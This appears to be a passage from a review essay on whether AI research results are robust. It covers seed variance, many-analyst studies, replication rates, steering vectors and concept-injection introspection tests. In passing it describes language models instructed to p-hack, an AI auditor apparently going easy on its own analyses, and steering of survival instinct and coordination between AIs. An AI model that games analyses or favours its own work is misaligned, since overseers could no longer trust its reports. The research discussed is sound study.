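Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for any of the Open-RS models, for STILL-3, or for Light-R1, which started from a larger R1-Distill model. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on AIME'24, but their gains shrank on AIME'25, a newer set of problems. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

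These verdicts are slightly harsher than the numbers justify. STILL-3 gained six points on AIME'24. Given run-to-run variation, the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is about 2.3 points, so the gain is 2.6 standard errors and would normally count as significant. On AIME'25 STILL-3 gained 1.7 points, which is well within the noise. It seems to have made a real gain on the 2024 problems that mostly did not carry over to the 2025 problems.

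LIMR, another model trained by reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern more clearly. It scored 30.7 on AIME'24, ten points above the model it started from, but 7.8 on AIME'25, where the starting model scored 8.7. It did keep a 12-point gain on MATH500. Supervised fine-tuning (here, training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions) gave more durable gains. OpenThinker beat its starting model by 18 points on AIME'24 and 19 on AIME'25.

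The size of the gains explains this outcome about as well as a complexity penalty does, though reinforcement learning does have more delicate settings than imitation. A gain of 18 points will survive noise that would hide a gain of two, whichever training method produced it. Two models trained by reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero, also made large gains that lasted.

### Retraining with twelve seeds

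Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each model many times, but they had only the single version its developers released, so they could not measure how much chance in training affects results. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training itself in *DataFlex-RL*, which tested whether reinforcement learning works better when a model learns only from selected answers, when some answers get more weight, or when the mix of maths, logic and science questions shifts during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-base in 13 configurations, including two plain controls, and used the same 12 seeds for each, making 156 runs.

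Plain training raised the average score by 7.8 points. None of the eight methods for selecting or weighting answers clearly beat it, with average differences from −0.90 to +0.08 points. The three adaptive mixtures scored 0.16 to 0.61 points higher than a fixed mixture, but all three confidence intervals included zero. A method that keeps the half of the answers with the strongest learning signal was ahead of the other selection methods after three seeds, but had fallen below plain training after all twelve.

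This is a fairly direct test of elaborate methods against a simple one, and it found no clear benefit from the added complexity. Small benefits remain possible, since the interval for the best mixture runs from −0.02 to 1.25 points. Liang and colleagues also say that other hyperparameters or longer training might produce gains.

They also found that the choice of benchmarks could change which method won. They ranked the methods on nine configurations of a related model, once by six mostly mathematical tests and once by all twelve. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33. With nine items, that is indistinguishable from no correlation, but even no correlation would mean that the ranking on six tests did not help predict the ranking on all twelve. Rankings that used all twelve tests but weighted them differently agreed well (0.88).

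The project also had an implementation error. An evaluation program had given zero, without any warning, for mathematics tasks it did not support, so the team had to throw out an earlier set of scores for a Llama model.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of this kind of training, argues that the field is repeating the crisis Henderson and colleagues described. It says researchers report results from single seeds and treat the best score during training as the final one.

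### What the seed controls

A paper may report a seed check that covers only a small part of the noise. For *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, researchers ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured. But the model always picked its likeliest next word, so the seed had almost nothing to change. The paper itself warns against using these figures to compare models, because the choice of test questions creates much more uncertainty. (Always picking the likeliest word does not remove the noise everywhere. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that reasoning scores still varied between runs under that setting.)

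In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from rules that have exceptions, the seed determined the questions. Each of eight models kept very similar scores across 20 fresh draws of questions, and the draws shared about 95% of the variance in accuracy. This is reassuring about large differences between models but less so about small ones, because the shared percentage will be high whenever some models are much better than others.

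Changing the training seed can move a result by more than the usual margin of error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on a 1,000-question benchmark, where that margin is ±3.4 points. When one recipe was retrained with only the seed changed, the variation was roughly twice that. The paper concluded that it had been reporting differences too small for its test to detect.

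*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a model's error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as its training dataset grew through four sizes, all with seed 42. The change in error was statistically significant for one of the increases in size. Retraining with three new seeds at each size gave a flat average error, between 3.97% and 4.07%. The original significance test accounted for random variation in the test questions but not between training runs.

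Safety techniques that involve retraining a model are exposed to the same problem, and a thousand extra test questions would not fix it.

### One dataset, many analysts

Analysis choices are harder to average away than random seeds, which are arbitrary, because a researcher usually has a reason for each choice. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 would mean no difference.

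They also cite a later project in which 73 teams analysed the same question about immigration. The features of the analyses that the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained. This is a problem for any penalty based on counting choices, because the recorded choices explained very little of the variance. Balaji and colleagues built their software partly to find "silent" decisions, which appear in an analyst's code but not in the written report.

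AI agents have made such studies easier to run. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four language models carry out 4,946 complete analyses of three datasets: the referee data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and an American election survey. All analysts of a given dataset had to estimate the same quantity. Their instructions came in five versions, or personas. One only posed the question, one called the hypothesis plausible, one called it implausible, and two told the analyst to look for supporting evidence. The stronger of these last two openly encouraged p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant).

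Moving from the sceptical persona to the p-hacking one raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. Those figures measure how far deliberate searching can push a result. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference, which matches the human studies, where analysts' prior beliefs had little to do with their findings. But even sound analyses of the election data disagreed about the direction of the effect.

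An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses by the p-hacking persona and 23% of those by the neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and its own analyses were rejected least often, so its judgement may not have been impartial.

In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study and let them make the choices it left unstated. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so for that analysis at least, those choices hardly affected the result.

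Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, used a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices and reports the full range of results. They reanalysed a study, co-written by Cassee, of whether automatic testing of new code affects how programmers review each other's work. The original method fits one trend to the months before a project adopts automatic testing and another to the months after. Cassee and Feldt identified nine decisions with defensible alternatives, which combine into 3,072 analysis pipelines. Only six pipelines reproduced the published results, and changing any one of the nine decisions could flip a result.

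They had picked a method known for giving researchers a lot of freedom, and earlier studies using it had already produced conflicting results, so six in 3,072 is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

### A random sample of studies

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA, gives a better idea of what is typical. It sampled papers published between 2009 and 2018 across the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports 504 reanalyses by 457 researchers, covering 100 studies. At least five people independently reanalysed one claim from each study.

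The analysts reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no clear effect in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%. Effect sizes matched less often than conclusions did, with only 34% of the new estimates falling within a narrow band around the original.

For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original authors. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree for only 22% of claims. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in some claims, as one would expect if some conclusions are much more fragile than others.

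All the reanalysts agreed on 47% of claims from experiments but only 27% of claims from observational data, where analysts usually have more variables to choose from and more adjustments to make. This is some of the better evidence that conclusions are less robust when analysts have more choices. However, Aczel and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the difference is only just statistically significant with 36 experiments and 64 observational studies.

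Larger samples did not visibly make conclusions less sensitive to the choice of analysis. That makes sense, because more data reduces sampling error but does not settle which analysis is right. Aczel and colleagues argue that preregistration would not settle it either. It stops researchers from picking whichever analysis looks best, but the analysis they register is still one of many they could have defended.

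### Do complicated claims replicate less?

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) used new data to test claims from 164 papers in the SCORE sample. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications.

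The definition of a successful replication is also a protocol choice. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The rate was lowest when the original effect had to fall inside the replication's confidence interval, and highest when the original and new data were pooled and the combined effect had to be significant. Pooling is lenient because the combined data include the original result that the replication is meant to test.

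They did not investigate which features of a study predicted success, so their results don't show whether complicated claims did worse. Earlier work compared simple and complicated claims more directly, by separating main effects from interactions. A main effect is a claim that one thing changes another, for example that a drug lowers blood pressure. An interaction is a claim that the change is larger in one condition than in another, for example that the drug works better in women than in men. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), 23 of 49 main or simple effects replicated (47%), compared with 8 of 37 interactions (22%). In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019), Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues trained statistical models on data from several replication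 projects and found that this distinction helped predict whether a result would replicate, as did the original study's sample size and effect size.

Low statistical power could explain much of that difference. Suppose an experiment divides n people equally among four groups to test two treatments separately and together. If the outcome has standard deviation σ, the standard error of a main effect is 2σ/√n. An interaction is a difference between two differences, and its standard error is twice as large, 4σ/√n. Researchers would therefore need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and sixteen times as many to detect an interaction half that size.

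If the experiment has 80% power for the main effect, it has only about 11% power for an interaction half that size. In the earlier Bayesian example, that loss of power alone would cut a reader's confidence after a positive result from 87% to a little under 50%. Ten independent tries would cause about the same drop, but low power causes it even without searching, fragile choices or mistakes.

The interactions may have had problems besides low power. A researcher who finds no main effect can usually look for an interaction with age, sex or some other variable, and we cannot tell from the replication rates alone whether interactions failed to replicate because of such searching or because of low power.

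Statistical power has less to do with the gap between experiments and observational studies in SCORE's reanalyses, because the reanalysts used the original data and results from larger samples were no more robust. It may still have had some influence, since a small change in method can make a barely significant result nonsignificant.

Some of Tyner and colleagues' failed replications probably missed real but small effects. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but most of those effects turned out smaller than reported. With the median replication sample of 545, the power to detect a correlation of 0.10 is only about 65%.

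### Predicting which results will replicate

SCORE tested three automated systems for predicting replication, and none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). This gives some reason to doubt that complexity is a good guide to which findings fail, because if it were, a formula that used it should be able to pick them out. Earlier studies had suggested that such systems would do better. The model of Altmejd and colleagues, for instance, was right about 70% of the time.

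Human forecasters did better, with forecasts that were right 76% of the time when collected through group discussion and 78% of the time when collected through prediction markets. These figures are somewhat flattering because each uses the scoring metric most favourable to that method. About half of the papers replicated, so giving the same forecast for every paper would have been right about half the time. The forecasters evidently noticed something useful, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was complexity.

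The programme also found that reproducibility, robustness, replicability and other measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so knowing that a result reproduces is little help in predicting whether it will replicate. Reproduction depended heavily on what the original researchers shared. The SCORE teams exactly reproduced 77% of papers that came with data and code, but only 11% of those where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Rebuilding a dataset adds many steps and undocumented choices, so one would expect a lower rate from either a narrow working range or accumulated errors.

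### From human subjects to language models

SCORE's percentages would be poor base rates for AI safety. They come from positive findings about people in papers that are now at least eight years old, whereas researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times in an afternoon.

The arithmetic of interactions does apply to AI research. To show that a safeguard works on large models but not on small ones, or that an effect appears only after a certain kind of training, researchers have to compare one difference with another. They can easily reduce some of the noise by asking more questions, but that doesn't increase the number of models. A team that tests two large models and two small ones has a sample of four for any general claim about size, however many answers it collects.

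The many-analyst and multiverse studies apply less directly to safety experiments, because they all began with a finished dataset. Safety researchers usually create their data as well as analyze it, by writing prompts, picking models and deciding how strongly to intervene. A multiverse analysis of their saved transcripts could try different judges and scoring rules, but it would leave those earlier choices fixed.

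## Steering vectors across inputs and models

Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations. They are a good test of whether complex methods make findings less reliable, because steering is simple and needs no training. If complexity were the main reason findings fail, steering results should hold up better than most.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced what has become the standard version, contrastive activation addition (CAA). It has four steps:

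1. Collect multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. A question about corrigibility (willingness to be corrected) might ask whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks.
2. Make two prompts from each question, one ending with the letter of each answer. Run both through the model and record the activations at the letter, at a chosen layer L.
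3. Subtract the activations for the opposite answer from those for the target answer, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. While the model responds to new prompts, add this average to its activations at layer L, multiplied by a chosen strength.

In symbols, with n questions pᵢ, target answers cᵢ⁺ and opposite answers cᵢ⁻,

v = (1/n) Σ [a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁺) − a_L(pᵢ, cᵢ⁻)]

h′ = h + λv

Here a_L denotes the activations at layer L, v is the steering vector, λ is the steering strength, and h and h′ are the activations before and after steering. The two prompts in a pair differ only in their last letter, so subtracting their activations should cancel most of the question's content.

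The formula doesn't specify the questions, the layer, the positions in the text at which to read activations and add the vector, the strength, or the measure of success. Researchers who use the name CAA have made different choices. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) adds it at every position, including those in the prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) adds it only at the last position.

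The original results were good. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, with 50 test questions for each. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
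| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Subtracting each behaviour's vector weakened all seven behaviours, and adding it strengthened all of them except sycophancy, which fell slightly. When the models wrote free-form answers instead of picking a letter, GPT-4's ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven. For four of the seven, adding the vector raised the probability of the behaviour more than a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) asking for it did.

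Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying every layer on the same 50 test questions, which could introduce selection bias. This probably did little harm, because the steering effect peaked at similar layers for every behaviour, and Tan and colleagues later chose the same layer, 13, for the smaller model using separate validation questions.

### Averages and individual inputs

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each input separately, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they took the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next word) for the target answer and subtracted its logit for the other answer. They recorded this difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and called the slope of the resulting line the steerability. On several datasets, the slope was negative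 for almost half the inputs, so adding the vector made the model less inclined to give the target answer for those inputs.

For example, Panickssery and colleagues had reported a sizeable average increase in preference for immediate reward, but Tan and colleagues found that the inputs for this behaviour fell into two clusters that responded very differently to the vector. Results for corrigibility were more consistent, with most inputs grouped around a high steerability.

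Some of this variation came from the answer format. On many datasets, the vector worked better when the target answer was one letter ("A" or "B") rather than the other, and there was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the letters and words in the training questions, so more careful balancing would not remove the problem.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found much the same with Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% on individual datasets.

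A steering vector can fail on many inputs even when its average effect is well established. Suppose the effects on individual inputs follow a bell curve with a third of them below zero, meaning that the vector pushes those inputs the wrong way. The average effect is then 0.43 standard deviations above zero. Braun and colleagues used 500 test questions per dataset, so the standard error of the average is 1/√500, or 0.045 standard deviations. The average would be more than nine standard errors above zero. Searching through protocol choices could not plausibly produce that result from noise, and a replication with fresh questions would almost certainly succeed.

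That matters to anyone using a vector as a safeguard, because a safeguard has to work on each input. But the figure of a third may overstate the practical harm, because it includes falls in the logit difference that are too small to change the model's answer.

### When steering works

Defenders of steering can argue that it works when the behaviour has a consistent direction in the model's activations, and that researchers can check for this in advance. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each training pair, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On datasets where the individual differences were more closely aligned with the vector, steering had larger effects and shifted fewer inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended.

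A second measure also predicted success. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the target and opposite answers along that line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. A high d′ means that the two groups barely overlap. Both measures come from the training activations, so a researcher can calculate them before steering anything.

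*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends this work, proposes the measures as a practical diagnostic. Braun concludes that CAA is unreliable when a single straight direction is too simple to capture how the model represents a behaviour. The thesis also illustrates how the two groups could overlap along the line joining their averages while a different straight direction separates them well. In that case a linear method could still work, and the problem would be using averages to find the direction.

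Low agreement may also have a duller cause. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that the activations always separate by answer letter, whatever the behaviour. Suppose each pair's difference consists of a behaviour part b and a letter part ℓ at right angles to it, and that ℓ changes sign depending on which letter is the target. Averaging over balanced pairs removes ℓ, but the cosine similarity between any one difference and the average is

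|b| / √(|b|² + |ℓ|²)

This is 0.71 if the two parts are equally large and 0.32 if the letter part is three times as large as the behaviour part. So a low score could occur just because the behaviour part is smaller than the letter part.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) offers a further reason for uneven results: CAA does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. A prompt the model would have refused anyway gets the same push towards refusal as one it would have answered.

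The diagnostic is promising, but the evidence for it comes from one fairly old model answering multiple-choice questions.

### How much the choices matter

Braun and colleagues also tested how the type of training prompt affects steering. They built vectors from seven types, which differed in whether the answer letter was already in place, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether the prompt included five worked examples. Averaged over all 36 datasets, every type moved the model in the intended direction and none was clearly best. The claim that steering works on average therefore does not depend on which of these types is used. The choice mattered more on the six least steerable datasets, where some types produced a negative average effect.

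Vectors built from different random samples of 5 to 30 training questions varied widely. With 200 or more questions, they were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

A penalty based on counting choices does not explain these results well. CAA is one of the least complicated methods in safety research, so the penalty would be small. The number of choices also cannot explain why some datasets did much worse than others in Braun and colleagues' study, because it did not vary. The study varied the behaviour but kept the same model, layer, strength, metric and number of training questions, and the share of inputs that moved backwards ranged from 3% to 50%.

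Methodological choices matter more when researchers use steering vectors for harder tasks. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards 36 writing styles. They tuned each vector separately, testing about twenty combinations of strength and layer (from two layers) on five questions, and kept the setting that expressed the style most strongly while the text stayed coherent. Even on the kind of question used for tuning, some styles barely appeared or made the text incoherent. In both models, bullet points and a formal tone worked well, but rhyme and screenplay format worked badly.

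They then applied the tuned vectors to writing emails and summaries. Many styles became much weaker, but a few, including the style of a tweet, became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, since one AI judge scored answers to the short questions from 0 to 100 and another scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2.

Applying two vectors at once cut the average style score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed no sign of the requested styles or showed their opposites. The methods that kept the text coherent tended to weaken the styles, and Subbiah and colleagues suspect that the strength needs retuning with each added vector. This looks more like a complexity penalty, because each vector has its own settings and results get worse as they accumulate. But the vectors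 may also interfere with each other, which would hurt the results even if every setting were ideal.

Changing the prompt without changing the task impaired steering less. Tan and colleagues added instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, then applied vectors they had made without those instructions. Steering was somewhat weaker on average, but the datasets that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

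### Comparison with plain prompting

Conclusions about steering can change completely with the choice of comparison method and metric. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

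Prompting scored 0.894 on average and the best fine-tuning method 0.741. ReFT-r1, a new method that learns a steering direction by training, scored 0.543. Difference-in-means, which uses the same subtraction as CAA, scored 0.239. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half, so poor tuning of the strength is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Difference-in-means scored about twice as high at the earlier layer of the 9B model as at the later one (0.322 against 0.158).

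This seems to contradict Panickssery and colleagues, who found that steering often beat a system prompt, but the two tests have little in common. Theirs measured the probability of an answer letter for seven behaviours, while Wu and colleagues judged whole written responses for hundreds of concepts. The training examples also differed, since CAA uses pairs that are identical except for a letter. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples containing the concept, and the Gemma model wrote the others in response to separate instructions, so the subtraction would also pick up differences between the two models' writing.

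The same simple vectors detected concepts very well. Difference-in-means scored 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, level with the best methods in the comparison. Evidently, a direction can be good for detecting a concept but poor for steering a model to produce it.

Some of AxBench's rankings depended on protocol choices. In the original comparison, sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, scored only 0.165 for steering, while LoRA, a fine-tuning method, scored 0.615. Wu and colleagues attributed the autoencoders' low score partly to poor feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, and the autoencoders then came close to LoRA.

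### Different vectors, similar effects

Braun and colleagues' seven prompt types worked about equally well but produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so it is doubtful that any one of them is the single direction for a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can never identify a unique direction.

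Their argument starts from the fact that a small push λv changes the model's logits by approximately λJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations. If there is some direction v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. The difficulty is that J changes from prompt to prompt, and a single v₀ would have to satisfy the condition for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not measure J. They inferred that such directions are plentiful from the fact that activations vary along relatively few dimensions.

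They also tested five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random directions at right angles to a steering vector hardly changed how strongly the outputs showed the trait. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their cutoff of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But in a later test, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, on prompts of the same kind as those used to make the vector. They attribute this to noisier trait classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation and would normally make d smaller.

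Adding a random direction as long as the steering vector did change the outputs as a whole, moving the logits between 54% and 105% as far as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this was 27% to 53% less than the change from replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. Geometry alone would produce most of that gap. Replacing a vector with one of equal length at right angles to it moves it by √2 times its length, whereas adding the random direction moves it by only one length. If every direction affected the logits equally, the ratio of the two logit changes would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

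The experiments support the claim that many different vectors can produce similar trait scores, but they do not show that the added directions are inert. This is an objection to treating a vector as the model's own concept of politeness, but not to using it to make the model more polite. Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering works. The same assumption about what a vector represents matters for concept injection, in which researchers insert such a vector into a model and test whether the model can detect it.

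### Testing more models

Most of these studies used one or two models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three related methods, but not CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, DoLa, aims to make models more truthful. It compares the model's predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen. Its inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% on another older model, Pythia. Of the other eight models, three became less accurate and none improved. Changing DoLa's settings made little difference, so in this case the small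 number of models in the original work explains the weak results better than sensitivity to settings does.

They also found that the original work had mistakenly treated unnormalised scores as log-probabilities. Correcting this reduced Llama 7B's gain on another TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples of a task into a vector, so the model can do the task without seeing the examples. The tasks included translating words and naming capital cities. The table shows how often the vector recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt.

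| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, searched settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Searching for better settings raised the share of model and task combinations that reached the 90% mark from 20% to 52%, which suggests that function vectors work only within a narrow range of settings that differs between models. Some of the improvement is a selection effect, because Da Silva and colleagues searched many settings (8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 for a model with 32 layers) and reported the best score on the same 50 word pairs. Even with that advantage, nearly half the combinations fell short of the 90% mark.

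Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' size, architecture and training, but found no clear pattern. Task vectors did, however, work reasonably well on all seven of the larger models they tried.

For CAA, the choice of model may matter less than the choice of behaviour. Tan and colleagues tested two models that differed in size, architecture and training data, but largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Two models are a small sample, though, and Subbiah and colleagues found exceptions in the two they compared. The vector for using emojis worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama, while the reverse was true for onomatopoeia.

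## Tests of whether models notice planted concepts

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) reports that a language model can sometimes tell that a researcher has tampered with its activations. Lindsey works at Anthropic and ran the experiments on the company's own Claude models. The experiments involve more protocol choices than ordinary steering does. Within about a year, at least eight other teams had tried some version of the main experiment, so we can check how far a reader in 2025 would have been right to distrust the result because of its complexity.

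### Lindsey's protocol

In the main experiment, Lindsey planted a concept in the model and asked whether it noticed anything. There were four steps:

1. Make a vector for each of 50 words, by recording the model's activations as it is about to discuss the word and subtracting the average for other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
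3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at one layer.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answer. To succeed, the model must report an injected thought before it mentions the concept, and must name the concept correctly.

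Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials.

Lindsey had to make at least eleven protocol choices: the model, the words, the method of computing the vectors, the layer, the strength, where in the text the injection starts, whether it continues during the answer, the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature, the judge and the definition of success.

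The 20% success rate comes from the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and one of the two best strengths. Selecting the best settings may have inflated the rate, but it could not have produced it from false alarms alone. Suppose each setting had only 50 trials, one per word, and the true success rate was 3%, about the highest false-alarm rate consistent with seeing none in 100. The chance of ten or more successes at a given setting would then be about two in a million.

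In one variation, Lindsey's prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was similar (18% of 50 trials), so the model was probably not claiming to detect a thought just to mention the concept. When Lindsey left out the explanation and simply asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. In another check, which later critics focused on, Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often.

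### The first replications

Researchers outside Anthropic can't edit a Claude model's activations, so they have had to use other models. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, Vogel (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Vogel injected the vector at 22 layers at once, removed it before asking the question, and measured the probability of "yes" as the model's next word rather than grade a written answer.

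At first, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.15% to 0.52%. Vogel then added to the prompt the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a passage explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier activations. With these additions, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 53%. With filler text of the same length instead, the probability reached only 4%, so the longer prompt does not fully explain the increase.

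In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) extended this to nine concepts. The explanatory passage raised the model's average probability of saying yes after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The 39.9% is not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because here the model did not have to name the concept.

They tried 24 prompts, pairing each of four descriptions of the intervention with each of five background texts and with no background text. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from 42% to 84%; guessing would score 50%. The best prompt was a stretch of meaningless filler followed by a vague question about whether any concept seemed salient. A model might answer that question correctly because the injection had made the concept salient, without noticing any tampering. The explanatory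 passage had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026; first version December 2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It seemed to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy. But the same injections pushed it about as much towards answering "yes" to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the most successful setting, the logit for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the unrelated ones. The two shifts were almost identical at all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

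Hahami and colleagues then set tasks that the model could not solve just by being biased towards answering "yes". The model identified which of ten sentences had received an injection, with up to 88% accuracy, and which of two had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy. It succeeded only when they injected at early layers.

However, locating an injection may not require much introspection. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a similar task with nine sentences and trained a probe to find the altered one from the model's activations. The probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, even when the model's weights were still random. Evidently, an injection leaves a trace that later parts of any such network can detect.

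### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the closest replication of Lindsey's protocol, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in the control trials, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

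The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly at most 14% of the time at any layer, and Llama at most 13%, even with a judge that accepted loosely related words. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong guesses would likely resemble that concept.

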